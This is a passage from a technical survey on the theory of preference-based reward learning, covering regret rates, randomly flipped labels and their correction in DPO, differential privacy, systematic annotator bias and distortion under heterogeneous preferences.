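Weakening the penalty is also the only general way to turn a small KL-regularised regret into a small simple regret. As in the bound of Nika and colleagues, the penalty can add as much as log(1/q)/η to simple regret, where q is the probability that the reference policy gives the best response. To reduce this term to ε, the developer needs an η of about log(1/q)/ε. Substituting that into η/ε gives the slow rate again, log(1/q)/ε². KL-regularised bounds are useful to a developer who wants the penalised policy itself, perhaps because it keeps answers varied or limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but they don't provide a faster way to reach the highest true reward.

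### Judging only the top-ranked response

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang keeps the training procedure but changes how regret is measured. His measure, which he calls temperature-zero regret, is the gap in true reward between the best response and the response that the reward model ranks highest. This is the simple regret of the greedy policy.

The two kinds of regret differ when a reward model ranks responses correctly but gets the sizes of their rewards wrong. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1 and the estimate is 2. The top-ranked response is still the better one, so choosing it gives zero regret. The KL-penalised policy at η = 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, instead of the 73% it would with the true gap, and its KL-regularised regret is 0.067. This second regret depends on the sizes of rewards, but Sriraman and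 Block question whether any meaningful numerical reward exists, beyond an ordering, if people only ever compare responses.

Kang makes two main assumptions:

- The class of reward functions is compact (roughly, bounded and without missing limit points) and contains the true reward.
- Every function in the class has a single best response to almost every prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin.

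The regret of the top-ranked response then falls as e^(−cn) for a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, where the constant c depends on the problem. The proof resembles the vote between two responses:

1. Because of the margin, a reward function either chooses correctly on almost every prompt or has at least some fixed amount of regret.
2. Any function with that much regret also predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount γ.
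3. The probability that n random labels hide a difference of γ falls exponentially with n.

When regret falls exponentially with the number of labels, reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels. Online, the expected regret in each round also falls exponentially. Because the series e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + e^(−3c) + … has a finite sum for any c > 0, expected cumulative regret stays below a constant however long training lasts.

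That constant covers only the top-ranked responses, which people may never see during training. The system shows them responses drawn from the KL-penalised policy. With two responses, a gap of 1 in true reward and η = 1, even the ideal version of that policy picks the worse response 27% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the responses shown would lose about 2,700 in true reward, even if the top-ranked response had been correct since round 50.

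The theorem's constants are also far from practical. Suppose two candidate reward functions each rate one of two responses 0.5 higher than the other, but disagree about which one. With a fixed dataset, Kang's formula requires about 257,000 comparisons to guarantee a regret of 0.01, while the voting bound requires about 125, or 250 if half of the sampled pairs contain the same response twice. In the online setting, the exponent c is smaller by a further factor of e^(8ηB) for pairwise labels, where B is the largest reward after centring. This factor is nearly 3,000 when η = B = 1.

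Kang's simulations suggest that learning is much faster than these constants imply. He used six responses, prompts described by five numbers, and rewards that depend on 25 unknown weights. In 50 online runs at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, the regret of the top-ranked response was close to zero well before round 100. For fixed datasets, he averaged the regret over 200 runs and fitted two curves to it between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of regret, while a curve proportional to 1/n explained 65.6%.

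However, regret had already dropped to around 0.0001 at the start of that range, so comparing the curves is of little use for estimating how many labels it takes to reach 0.01. The comparison also comes from a single problem that Kang selected for its large gaps.

### Near-equal answers

Kang drew random problems until he found one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. He rejected 46 and kept the 47th, where the smallest lead was 0.27 and the average was 1.9. Such a lead on every prompt was therefore rare, even with only six possible responses.

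The assumption about the whole class is stricter still. If one reward function changes gradually into another that favours a different response to the same prompt, two responses must tie for best at some point, which breaks the margin. A class whose weights can vary continuously can therefore satisfy the assumption only if all its members agree on the best response, and then there is nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the class he fitted violates the assumption, since setting all weights to zero gives every response the same reward.

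The exponential rate probably doesn't need this part of the assumption. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error over labelled pairs suggests why, at least for linear rewards. If the data cover every direction well and the true reward has a margin, the top-ranked response is correct once the error is smaller than the margin. Solving the bound for the failure probability δ shows that the chance of a larger error falls exponentially with n. This would explain why the simulation worked although the fitted class didn't satisfy that part of the assumption.

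Assuming a margin in the true reward remains hard to defend for open-ended writing, because a language model can usually rephrase its best answer in many ways that are almost as good. If 1,000 answers have rewards spread at random between 0 and 1, the highest reward exceeds the next by only about 0.001 on average. Telling two such answers apart by vote would take millions of comparisons, and regret would not start to fall exponentially before then.

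Kang replies that the margin is meant to represent the smallest difference people can reliably notice. This is reasonable for regret, because confusing two answers 0.001 apart adds only 0.001 to the regret. But a developer who accepts any answer within ε of the best still has to rule out answers just outside that range, which in the worst case takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. The margin assumption suits multiple-choice questions, or problems with one correct result, better than essays. Even for those questions and problems, all correct solutions have to count as one response, because the theorem requires a unique best response.

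*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses an intermediate condition, which requires people to have a clear preference on most prompts but not all. Its parameter runs from 0, for no margin assumption, to 1, for noiseless choices. To see how such a condition changes the rate, suppose each prompt has two responses and its own vote with n comparisons, and the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging Δ·e^(−nΔ²/8) over these gaps gives about 4/n. The average falls as 1/n because regret on prompts near the worst gap of 2/√n is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the share of prompts near that gap. If small gaps are rarer, so that the share of prompts with a gap below t is proportional to t², the rate improves to n^(−3/2).

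The repeated judgments suggested earlier for checking a dataset can also be used to estimate this distribution, if people compare the best few answers to each prompt. Near-even votes on many prompts would be a reason to plan for the slow rate.

The table leaves out all constants, including the number of features, coverage and the size of the margin. For example, the 5 in the last row corresponds to 125 comparisons in the vote with a gap of 0.5.

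| Criterion | Main assumptions | Rate | Labels for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regret, worst case | Data cover the best policy; gaps can be arbitrarily small | 1/√n | 10,000 |
| KL-regularised regret, η = 1 | True reward is in the class; data cover the best penalised policy | η/n | 100 |
| KL-regularised regret, η = 50 | The same, with optimism or pessimism | 1/√n until regret reaches about 0.02, then η/n | 5,000 |
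| KL-regularised regret, η above 100 | The same, with optimism or pessimism | 1/√n down to this target | 10,000 |
| Simple regret, averaged over prompts | A separate vote on each prompt; gaps spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/n | 100 per prompt |
| Simple regret of the top-ranked response | True reward is in a compact class; uniform margin on almost every prompt | e^(−cn) | 5 |

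## Labels that are randomly reversed

A label can be wrong even when the annotator judged correctly. An annotator who prefers the first response may click on the second, or a script may swap two columns in part of the data. Suppose that after the annotator forms a preference, the label flips with the same probability q for every pair. This noise is added to the Bradley-Terry noise already in the preference.

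### What flips cost

The better response wins a recorded comparison if it won and the label stayed intact, or if it lost and the label flipped. If it wins clean comparisons with probability p, it therefore wins recorded ones with probability

(1 − q)·p + q·(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)·(p − 1/2).

Flipping each label with probability q brings the chance that a label favors the better response closer to one half, multiplying its distance from one half by 1 − 2q. The number of comparisons in the voting formula is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². The table uses a gap of 0.5, for which a vote needs about 100 clean comparisons. The last column is the effective sample size, (1 − 2q)²·n.

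| Flip rate q | Better response wins | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Comparisons for the vote | Clean labels that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 59.8% | 1.6 | 156 | 6,400 |
| 0.25 | 56.1% | 4 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 54.9% | 6.25 | 625 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 52.4% | 25 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 0.45 | 51.2% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Going from no flips to q = 0.05 raises the requirement by 23%, while going from 0.4 to 0.45 quadruples it.

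The factor 1/(1 − 2q)² is accurate for close pairs but underestimates the extra comparisons needed for clear pairs. At a gap of 6, a single clean comparison is almost always right, but with q = 0.25 a majority vote needs nine comparisons to be right 95% of the time. Measuring the size of a large gap is harder still. At q = 0.1, a standard error of 0.5 takes 25 comparisons instead of 16 if the gap is 0, but about 94,000 instead of 1,600 if the gap is 6. This is because flips at the larger gap produce about 45 times as many wins for the worse response as genuine judgments do, hiding the rare genuine wins needed to estimate the gap.

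### Correcting the loss

Much of the work on flips concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward, so that any policy π implies a reward

r(x, y) = (1/η)·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt,

where π_ref is the reference policy. The constant cancels in a comparison. At η = 1, a policy that doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another implies a gap of 2·log 2, or 1.39. DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the usual loss L(g) = −log s(g), where g is the implied gap between the recorded winner and the loser.

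A flip replaces L(g) with L(−g). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a new loss L* that equals the clean loss on average over flips. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible clean label:

- (1 − q)·L*(g) + q·L*(−g) = L(g)
- (1 − q)·L*(−g) + q·L*(g) = L(−g)

Multiplying the first by 1 − q and the second by q, then subtracting, gives

L*(g) = [(1 − q)·L(g) − q·L(−g)]/(1 − 2q).

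Training with this loss is called robust DPO, or rDPO. When q = 0.25 and g = 2, the clean loss is 0.13. The corrected loss is −0.87 if the label is intact and 3.13 if it was flipped, so its average is 0.75 × (−0.87) + 0.25 × 3.13 = 0.13, the same as the clean loss. The same correction works for training a reward model.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) describes the correction as shifting and scaling the labels. If a label is 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, the corrected label is (label − q)/(1 − 2q), where q is the probability that a label is reversed. At q = 0.25, a win counts as 1.5 and a loss as −0.5. If the first response wins 80% of clean comparisons, it wins 65% of recorded ones, and the corrected labels average 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.8.

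Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, uses the same two terms with a plus sign: (1 − q)·L(g) + q·L(−g). It keeps the policy from becoming too certain about any one label. But flips have already moved the odds towards one half, and smoothing moves them further in the same direction. With unlimited labels, the methods arrive at these values for the 80% example:

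| Labels and method | Winning probability fitted | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary DPO | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| q = 0.25, ordinary DPO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| q = 0.25, label smoothing | 0.575 | 0.30 |
| q = 0.25, rDPO | 0.80 | 1.39 |

A more obvious remedy is to build the flips into the likelihood and minimise −log[(1 − q)·s(g) + q·s(−g)]. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average differs from the clean loss. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) proves that it nevertheless reaches a near-optimal rate. With unlimited labels, the true gap still minimises this loss, so the difference in average is harmless.

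The likelihood also handles confident mistakes better. One label can add at most −log q to the negative log-likelihood, which is 1.39 at q = 0.25. The rDPO loss has no upper or lower limit, so a flexible policy can keep reducing it by pushing the probability of each recorded label closer to 1. The rDPO theory avoids this by limiting the size of the policy's parameters.

### Why correction cannot restore information

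In the 80% example, a clean label has a variance of 0.16 and a corrected one has a variance of 0.91. The corrected labels have the right average, but estimating that average equally well takes 5.7 times as many corrected labels as clean ones. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance of their loss stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2q. However, leaving out the division also shrinks the differences between policies that the loss is supposed to detect.

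One usually cannot find the flipped labels and correct them. Suppose 25% of labels are flipped at random, and a label records a loss for a response that should win 80% of the time. The chance that a flip caused the loss is 0.20/0.35, or 57%, so even someone who knew the true rewards could do little better than guess whether the label was flipped. Flips are easier to spot when one response is clearly better, but only for someone who already knows which one it is.

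### The regret bound and the coverage it needs

The bound of Chowdhury and colleagues applies to policies described by d features. It measures the true reward lost compared with the best policy under the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, rDPO's regret is at most of order

[η·√C/(κ·(1 − 2q))]·√(d/n),

where 1/κ is the same slope penalty as in the earlier bounds. The number of labels needed for a given regret therefore grows by 1/(1 − 2q)², as in the vote.

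C compares how much each feature varies under any policy in the class with how much it varies under the reference policy. If the reference policy cites a source in 1% of its answers and another policy cites one in half of its answers, C is at least 25, which makes the bound at least five times as large as with C = 1.

The theorem adds a term of order √C·(d/n)^(1/4) unless the sampled comparisons vary every feature enough, and halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. Zhou and colleagues show that this slow term came from a weakness in the proof, since their analysis of the same method gives a 1/√n rate. They also show that a corrected reward model combined with pessimism needs good coverage only of the policy used for comparison, whereas the bound for rDPO needs good coverage of every policy in the class. A developer with patchy data therefore has a reason to keep the separate reward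 model.

### Flipping labels on purpose

A stated preference can reveal personal information, such as a political opinion or an attitude to financial risk. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys, protects people by flipping their answers at random before anyone else sees them. Each person can then deny having given the recorded answer.

Local differential privacy makes this protection precise. It requires that no report be more than e^ρ times as likely under one true label as under the other. (Papers usually write ε for the privacy parameter; ρ avoids confusion with the target regret.) A given report has probability 1 − q if it matches the true label and q if it doesn't, so the condition is (1 − q)/q ≤ e^ρ. The smallest flip rate that satisfies it is

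q = 1/(1 + e^ρ), which gives 1 − 2q = (e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1).

| Privacy parameter ρ | Flip rate q | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.5, an observer who initially thought both preferences equally likely can be at most 62% sure of the true one after seeing the report. This protection makes 50,000 labels about as useful as 3,000 clean ones. The developer knows q exactly, and later training on the flipped labels does not weaken the privacy guarantee. *SquareχPO* (2025) also treats central privacy, in which the developer sees the raw labels and must only ensure that the trained model reveals little about any one of them.

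Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, give upper and lower bounds for KL-regularised regret with a fixed dataset. Their pessimistic method fits its reward model with the flips built into the likelihood. Its regret is at most of order

η·e^B·D²·log(N/δ)/((1 − 2q)²·n),

where B is the range of the rewards, D² measures how badly the data cover the best penalised policy, and N is the number of candidate reward functions. In the worst case, no private method can have regret below the order of the smaller of

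- η·C·log N/((e^ρ − 1)²·n)
- √(C·log N)/((e^ρ − 1)·√n)

where C is now a limit on how many times as likely the best penalised policy makes any response as the reference policy does.

For ρ up to 1, e^ρ − 1 is between 2 and 3.7 times 1 − 2q, so both bounds have the same effective sample size, (1 − 2q)²·n, up to a constant. The bounds still differ by the factor e^B, which appears only in the upper bound, and their effective sample sizes differ widely when privacy is weak. At ρ = 3, n private labels count as 364n in the lower bound, which is no real restriction, and as 0.82n in the upper bound.

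The same loss of information raises the bounds on the two kinds of regret by different amounts. At q = 0.4, the bound on KL-regularised regret is 25 times as high as with clean labels, because it is proportional to 1/n. Weng and colleagues prove a bound on simple regret proportional to 1/((1 − 2q)·√n), so this bound is only five times as high. Bringing either bound back to its original value takes 25 times as many labels.

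In the online setting, Wu, Thareja and colleagues obtain cumulative KL-regularised regret of order log T/(1 − 2q)² over T rounds, where q is the probability that a label is flipped. Flips therefore multiply the regret but do not make it grow faster with T. The online algorithm takes too much computation to run with large classes of reward functions, and they tested only the offline method.

Correction can also magnify other errors. Suppose an attacker overwrites 2% of the labels. If the attack comes before randomised response, the random flips weaken it and the correction restores it to its original strength. If it comes afterwards, the correction multiplies its effect by 1/(1 − 2q), which is about 4 at ρ = 0.5. Weng and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable. They use a squared loss for this case because the ordinary logarithmic loss is unbounded, which makes the attack's effect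 harder to control.

### Training without correction

As long as q is below one half, the better response in every pair still wins more than half of the recorded comparisons. With enough labels on each pair, a majority vote identifies the better response without correcting for the reversals or knowing q, so the simple regret of a policy that follows the vote falls to zero.

Without correction for the reversed labels, KL-regularised regret does not fall to zero, because the fit shrinks the gaps between responses and keeps the policy too close to the reference policy. If two responses have a gap of 1, with η = 1 and q = 0.25, the uncorrected fit estimates the gap as 0.47. The policy then picks the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%, and its regret stays near 0.03 however many labels are collected. Correction increases the variance of the estimate, though, and a large-sample calculation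 suggests that in this example it helps only after about 70 comparisons.

Flips can also distort the ranking when a model has to link responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 5, 0 and 4, and q is 0.25. People make only three kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | True gap | Gap fitted without correction |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | 6 | 1.09 |
| D with C | 4 | 1.05 |
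| B with D | 1 | 0.47 |

The fit places A 1.09 above C and B 1.05 + 0.47 = 1.52 above C. It therefore ranks B above A, although A is better by one point, and more labels of the same kind do not help. Correcting for the flips restores the true gaps. The problem also disappears if people compare every pair equally often, because the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their total wins, and flips preserve that order by shrinking every response's surplus or shortage of wins by the same factor. Real datasets rarely have this balance, so the guarantee for single pairs does not necessarily hold for a reward model.

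Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a case in which uncorrected training does work. They study DPO and two variants with other losses after a limited number of training steps. The prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, one where the first of two fixed answers is right and one where the second is. If the clusters are well separated, the share of new prompts that the model gets wrong stays close to zero for any flip rate below

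1/2 − (a constant)·((2 + c)/c)·√(log n/n),

where c measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. With c = 1 and a constant of 1, the tolerated flip rate is about 0.25 for 1,000 labels and 0.47 for 100,000. For less concentrated clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(c²·(1 − 2q)²). The theorem counts only wrong orderings, so it doesn't detect shrunken gaps. Two clusters with two fixed answers are also much simpler than open-ended writing.

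### When the flip rate is unknown

Correcting for reversed labels requires an estimate of q, the probability that a label is flipped, and close pairs cannot provide one. A gap of 0.5 with q = 0.25 produces a 56.1% win rate, almost the same as the 56.2% produced by a gap of 0.25 without flips. Developers should instead estimate q by buying repeated labels on pairs with an obvious winner. With q = 0.25, even the most obvious winner gets only about 75% of the labels, while without flips its share can approach 100%.

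Guessing the flip rate q too low is safer than guessing it too high. If the true rate is 0.25 and the first response wins 65% of recorded comparisons, assuming q = 0.1 gives a winning probability of 0.69 instead of 0.8. Assuming q = 0.35 gives a probability of 1, which implies an infinite reward gap. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing q by cross-validation. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes the flip rate for competing methods over a short list of values, and reports that assuming a positive rate when it isn't needed lowers accuracy.

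Another option is a loss for which q doesn't matter. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses that satisfy ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = K for some constant K. The average loss under flips is then

(1 − q)·ℓ(g) + q·ℓ(−g) = (1 − 2q)·ℓ(g) + q·K.

If a loss satisfies ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = K for every reward gap g, and labels are reversed with probability q below one half, the expected loss on the noisy labels is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The same reward model therefore minimises both. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(g) = 1/(1 + e^g), meets this condition with K = 1. The ordinary loss does not, because this sum grows with the size of the gap.

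The disadvantage of symmetric losses is that they recover the order of responses but not the size of the gaps between them. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the estimated gap goes to infinity, whether the better response wins 60% of the time or 90%. When a policy is trained directly with such a loss, the penalty weight no longer determines how far the policy should move from the reference policy. The sigmoid loss is also non-convex, so training may stop at a poor solution.

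Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model with the correct ranking yields a policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy. This guarantees some improvement but does not bound the regret, and it assumes unlimited labels and data on every pair. Symmetric losses don't recover the information lost to reversed labels, because the reversals still multiply the useful part of the loss by 1 − 2q.

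### Flip rates that vary

Suppose half the labels come from annotators who never flip a label and half from annotators with a flip rate of 0.4. The average flip rate is 0.2, and if the developer treats all labels alike, 10,000 of them are as informative as 3,600 clean ones on close pairs. If the developer knows who supplied each label and weights it by that annotator's reliability, the same 10,000 are as informative as 5,200 clean ones. Recording annotators' identities is therefore useful even when the developer can't get more labels.

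Im and Li remark that if each label has its own flip rate, their theorem still holds with the average rate. This is reasonable if the flip rate doesn't depend on the content. But if labels on tax questions flip 90% of the time and all others never do, the average can be low while the model learns the wrong answer to every tax question. To preserve the order of every pair, the flip rate must be below one half for each pair, not just on average.

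Mistakes are often more common on close pairs. To simulate this, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) raises the temperature in the Bradley-Terry model, which reverses many close judgments but almost no clear ones. This is the same as lowering b. The labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model, so only the scale of the rewards needs correcting.

One label may also flip more often than the other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a model with separate flip rates for the two possible labels. Suppose the label never flips when the response shown first wins, but flips 40% of the time when it loses. A response that should win 30% of comparisons is then recorded as winning 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of them when shown first, so the majority label is wrong even though both flip rates are below one half.

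Showing the responses in random order solves this. The same response wins only 18% of recorded comparisons when shown second, so its average over both orders is 38%, the same as a uniform flip rate of 0.2 would give. Nishimori and colleagues use this idea to reduce unequal flip rates to a single rate. The reduction works only if the order is unrelated to the responses. Random order does not correct the bias in one of their own examples, an annotator who favours a particular model's answers whatever their quality, because the annotator favours those answers in either position.

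## Errors that do not average out

Noise with a mean of zero averages out with enough labels, and a developer can correct for labels flipped at random. But annotators also make systematic errors. If they tend to overrate long answers, hiring more annotators with the same tendency will not remove the bias.

### The bias floor

Suppose the ratings of a response average B above its true reward and vary around that level with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings then has a mean squared error of

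B² + σ²/n.

More ratings reduce only the second term. The two terms are equal at n = σ²/B², and beyond that point no number of additional ratings can reduce the error by more than half.

In the table, annotators add 0.2 to every long answer and σ is 1, so the terms are equal at 25 ratings. The last column compares the long answer with a short one that is 0.1 better and gets unbiased ratings. The developer keeps whichever has the higher average rating.

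| Ratings per answer | Mean squared error, long answer | Chance of keeping the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 53% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0401 | nearly 100% |

More data makes the choice worse here, because the better answer could be chosen only through noise. This happens only when the bias exceeds the quality gap. If the short answer were better by 0.5, it would be chosen reliably despite the bias. If every response's bias is at most B in either direction, choosing the highest average eventually loses at most 2B relative to the best response.

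Annotators have personal biases as well as biases they all share. If the personal biases have standard deviation τ and M people supply n ratings in equal shares, the mean squared error becomes B² + τ²/M + σ²/n. With B = 0.2, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the error is 0.10 for 100 ratings from five people and 0.055 for 100 ratings from 50 people. Adding new annotators therefore reduces the error more than collecting extra ratings from the same ones, but it doesn't reduce the shared bias B.

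*Cognitive Science*, another research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. It proposes to test whether pooling raters, weighting them by confidence or letting them discuss a case improves alignment. Pooling should reduce errors caused by individual raters' quirks, but it helps little when all the raters lack the same knowledge, as when they judge code by reading it and cannot tell whether it will run.

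### Several biased sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bias affects online learning. In each of K episodes, the learner produces a sequence of actions and a fixed reference policy produces another. M sources, which may be people or AI models, each report which sequence is better. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's sequence may differ from an ideal judge's, but for every source the differences add up to at most ω over all episodes. Regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner's sequence.

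If the learner knows how its actions affect the environment and rewards are linear in d features, its regret is at most of order

d·√(K/M) + d·ω.

Every method has worst-case regret at least on the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω. Extra sources reduce the statistical term, √(K/M), but not the bias term, ω.

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two actions. The ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2. Every source is biased just enough to prefer each action to the reference with probability 1/2. The labels then contain no information about which action is better, so a learner that guesses loses ω/K in about half of the episodes, or ω/2 in total.

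With K = 10,000 and M = 4, the statistical term √(K/M) is 50. Bias outweighs it when ω exceeds 50, which is an average deviation of 0.005 per episode. At b = 1, a deviation of 0.005 on a close pair corresponds to a bias of only 0.02 in reward. Ignoring d and constants, going from 4 sources to 100 at ω = 50 lowers the sum of the two terms from 100 to 60, and no number of sources can bring it below 50. In general, bias outweighs the statistical term when the average deviation per episode exceeds 1/√(KM), which is about the standard error of an average over all KM labels, so the rule is the same as for the bias floor.

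A learner that ignores the bias can do far worse. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a learner that weights all labels equally and allows only for random noise has regret of order min(ω·√K, K). At K = 10,000 and ω = 50, that is 5,000, half the largest possible regret. The bias shifts the learner's estimates, and its error bars are too narrow to include the true values. The learner is optimistic, so it keeps choosing actions that look good only because of the bias.

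The remedy is to give less weight to comparisons that could have more influence. The algorithm measures how strongly the reward functions that are still plausible disagree about each comparison, relative to how much they disagree about the earlier ones. A comparison gets full weight if the square of this ratio is below a threshold, and half weight if the square is four times the threshold. A biased label does the most damage where there is little other data to contradict it, and the weights limit that damage without the algorithm having to identify which labels are biased.

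The limit on bias is much stricter than it looks because it must hold for any sequence of comparisons, including one that repeats the same pair K times. A judge whose opinions never change can therefore deviate by at most ω/K on any pair that the learner can repeat. A lasting preference for long answers that shifts the odds by 0.05 requires ω = 500 over 10,000 episodes and ω = 5,000 over 100,000. Because ω grows in proportion to the number of episodes, regret per episode never falls to zero, and the theorem guarantees only that it is at most on the order of the bias.

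The algorithm also needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and its guarantee fails if the bound is too low. If the learner must find out how the environment responds to its actions, regret has a further term that grows as √K. Extra sources don't reduce that term, since they all judge the same sequence of actions.

### The wrong model of the judge

A similar floor on the error appears when people judge by a different rule from the one the developer assumes. Maximum likelihood then finds the reward function whose predictions come closest to people's choices, but that function may not be the true one.

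Knox and colleagues study comparisons between short segments of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving. Developers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions fall less far short of the best decisions available. If actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

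value of its start − (sum of its rewards + value of its end),

where the value of a situation is the total reward that perfect decisions would collect from there on.

In one example, a car is speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Suppose the first car goes from a state with a value of 2 to one with a value of −3 and collects no reward or penalty on the way, so its regret is 5. The second goes from a value of 1 to a value of 2 and receives a penalty of 1 for the scrape, so its regret is 0. The summed-reward model predicts that 73% of people prefer the car about to crash, while the regret model predicts that 99% prefer the escape.

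Knox and colleagues tested which model better fits people's choices by collecting comparisons on Mechanical Turk for a simulated delivery task, in which the vehicle gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it runs into a sheep. The regret model predicted the choices better, and reward functions learned with it led to policies that better matched human preferences.

They also prove that when labels compare segments by summed reward, even unlimited labels that follow the model exactly can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever and collect 1 point per step. The added points are the unknown constant from the Bradley-Terry model, which matters here because the policy affects the number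 of steps.

The two models agree when both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and have predictable results. Two complete answers to a single question meet these conditions, so the problem mainly concerns robots and AI agents that people judge on fragments of a longer task. The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes people can recognise the best decision when they see it.

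### People who want different things

When groups of people value different things, no single true reward underlies their labels. A developer can still aim for the highest average reward across users, but two 2025 papers show why ordinary preference training may miss even that target.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a model which fits every individual may fit the population badly. Suppose each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, with half rating A 3 points above B and B 3 points above C, and the other half indifferent. Across the population, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry reward that reproduces these two figures predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 75%.

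Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average reward this can cost. Each user has a private reward between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses by a Bradley-Terry model with inverse temperature b. Distortion is the highest achievable average reward divided by what the trained policy achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited labels. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

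(b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

This is 1.08 at b = 1, 2.5 at b = 5 and 5.0 at b = 10.

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. At b = 5, suppose 19.9% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses A over another response 99% of the time, and the second group still chooses A 38% of the time because its preference is weak. Every comparison is therefore equally likely to go either way, even though A's average reward is 0.199 and every other response's is 0.080. A method can't identify A from these labels, so with many responses to choose from, it almost never picks A and loses about 0.12 in average reward, however many people it asks.

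Less noise makes this error worse, because the labels of very consistent judges don't show how strongly they prefer one option. Very noisy comparisons avoid the problem but require many more labels. With that much noise, the odds are nearly proportional to the gap in reward, so they average out correctly.

Ordinary RLHF does worse than the unavoidable minimum. Without a KL limit its distortion is at least about b when b is large, twice the minimum, and at most of order b². With a KL limit it can grow exponentially in b. Suppose b = 10 and there are three responses:

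| Response | Reward for 99.9% of users | Reward for 0.1% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Both A and B nearly always lose to C. B wins about 10 times in 10,000, because a few people prefer it to C, and A wins about 6 times. If C appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B, these rare wins determine the fitted rewards, and the reward model scores B above A. This error would be harmless if the policy could choose C, but if the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit leaves only A and B to choose from. RLHF then picks B, whose average reward is a hundredth of A's.

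The example needs labelled pairs that look very different from what the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the pairs resemble the policy's own responses. In a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues focus on this mismatch and analyse RLHF with clipped rewards. They describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Exponential distortion is thus a good reason to collect comparisons between the model's own responses, but it gives little reason to abandon RLHF.

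Gölz and colleagues also show that Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum distortion no matter how the pairs are sampled. This method skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In the example, it would choose A, which beats B 73% of the time. But at b = 10, it guarantees only a fifth of the best average reward.

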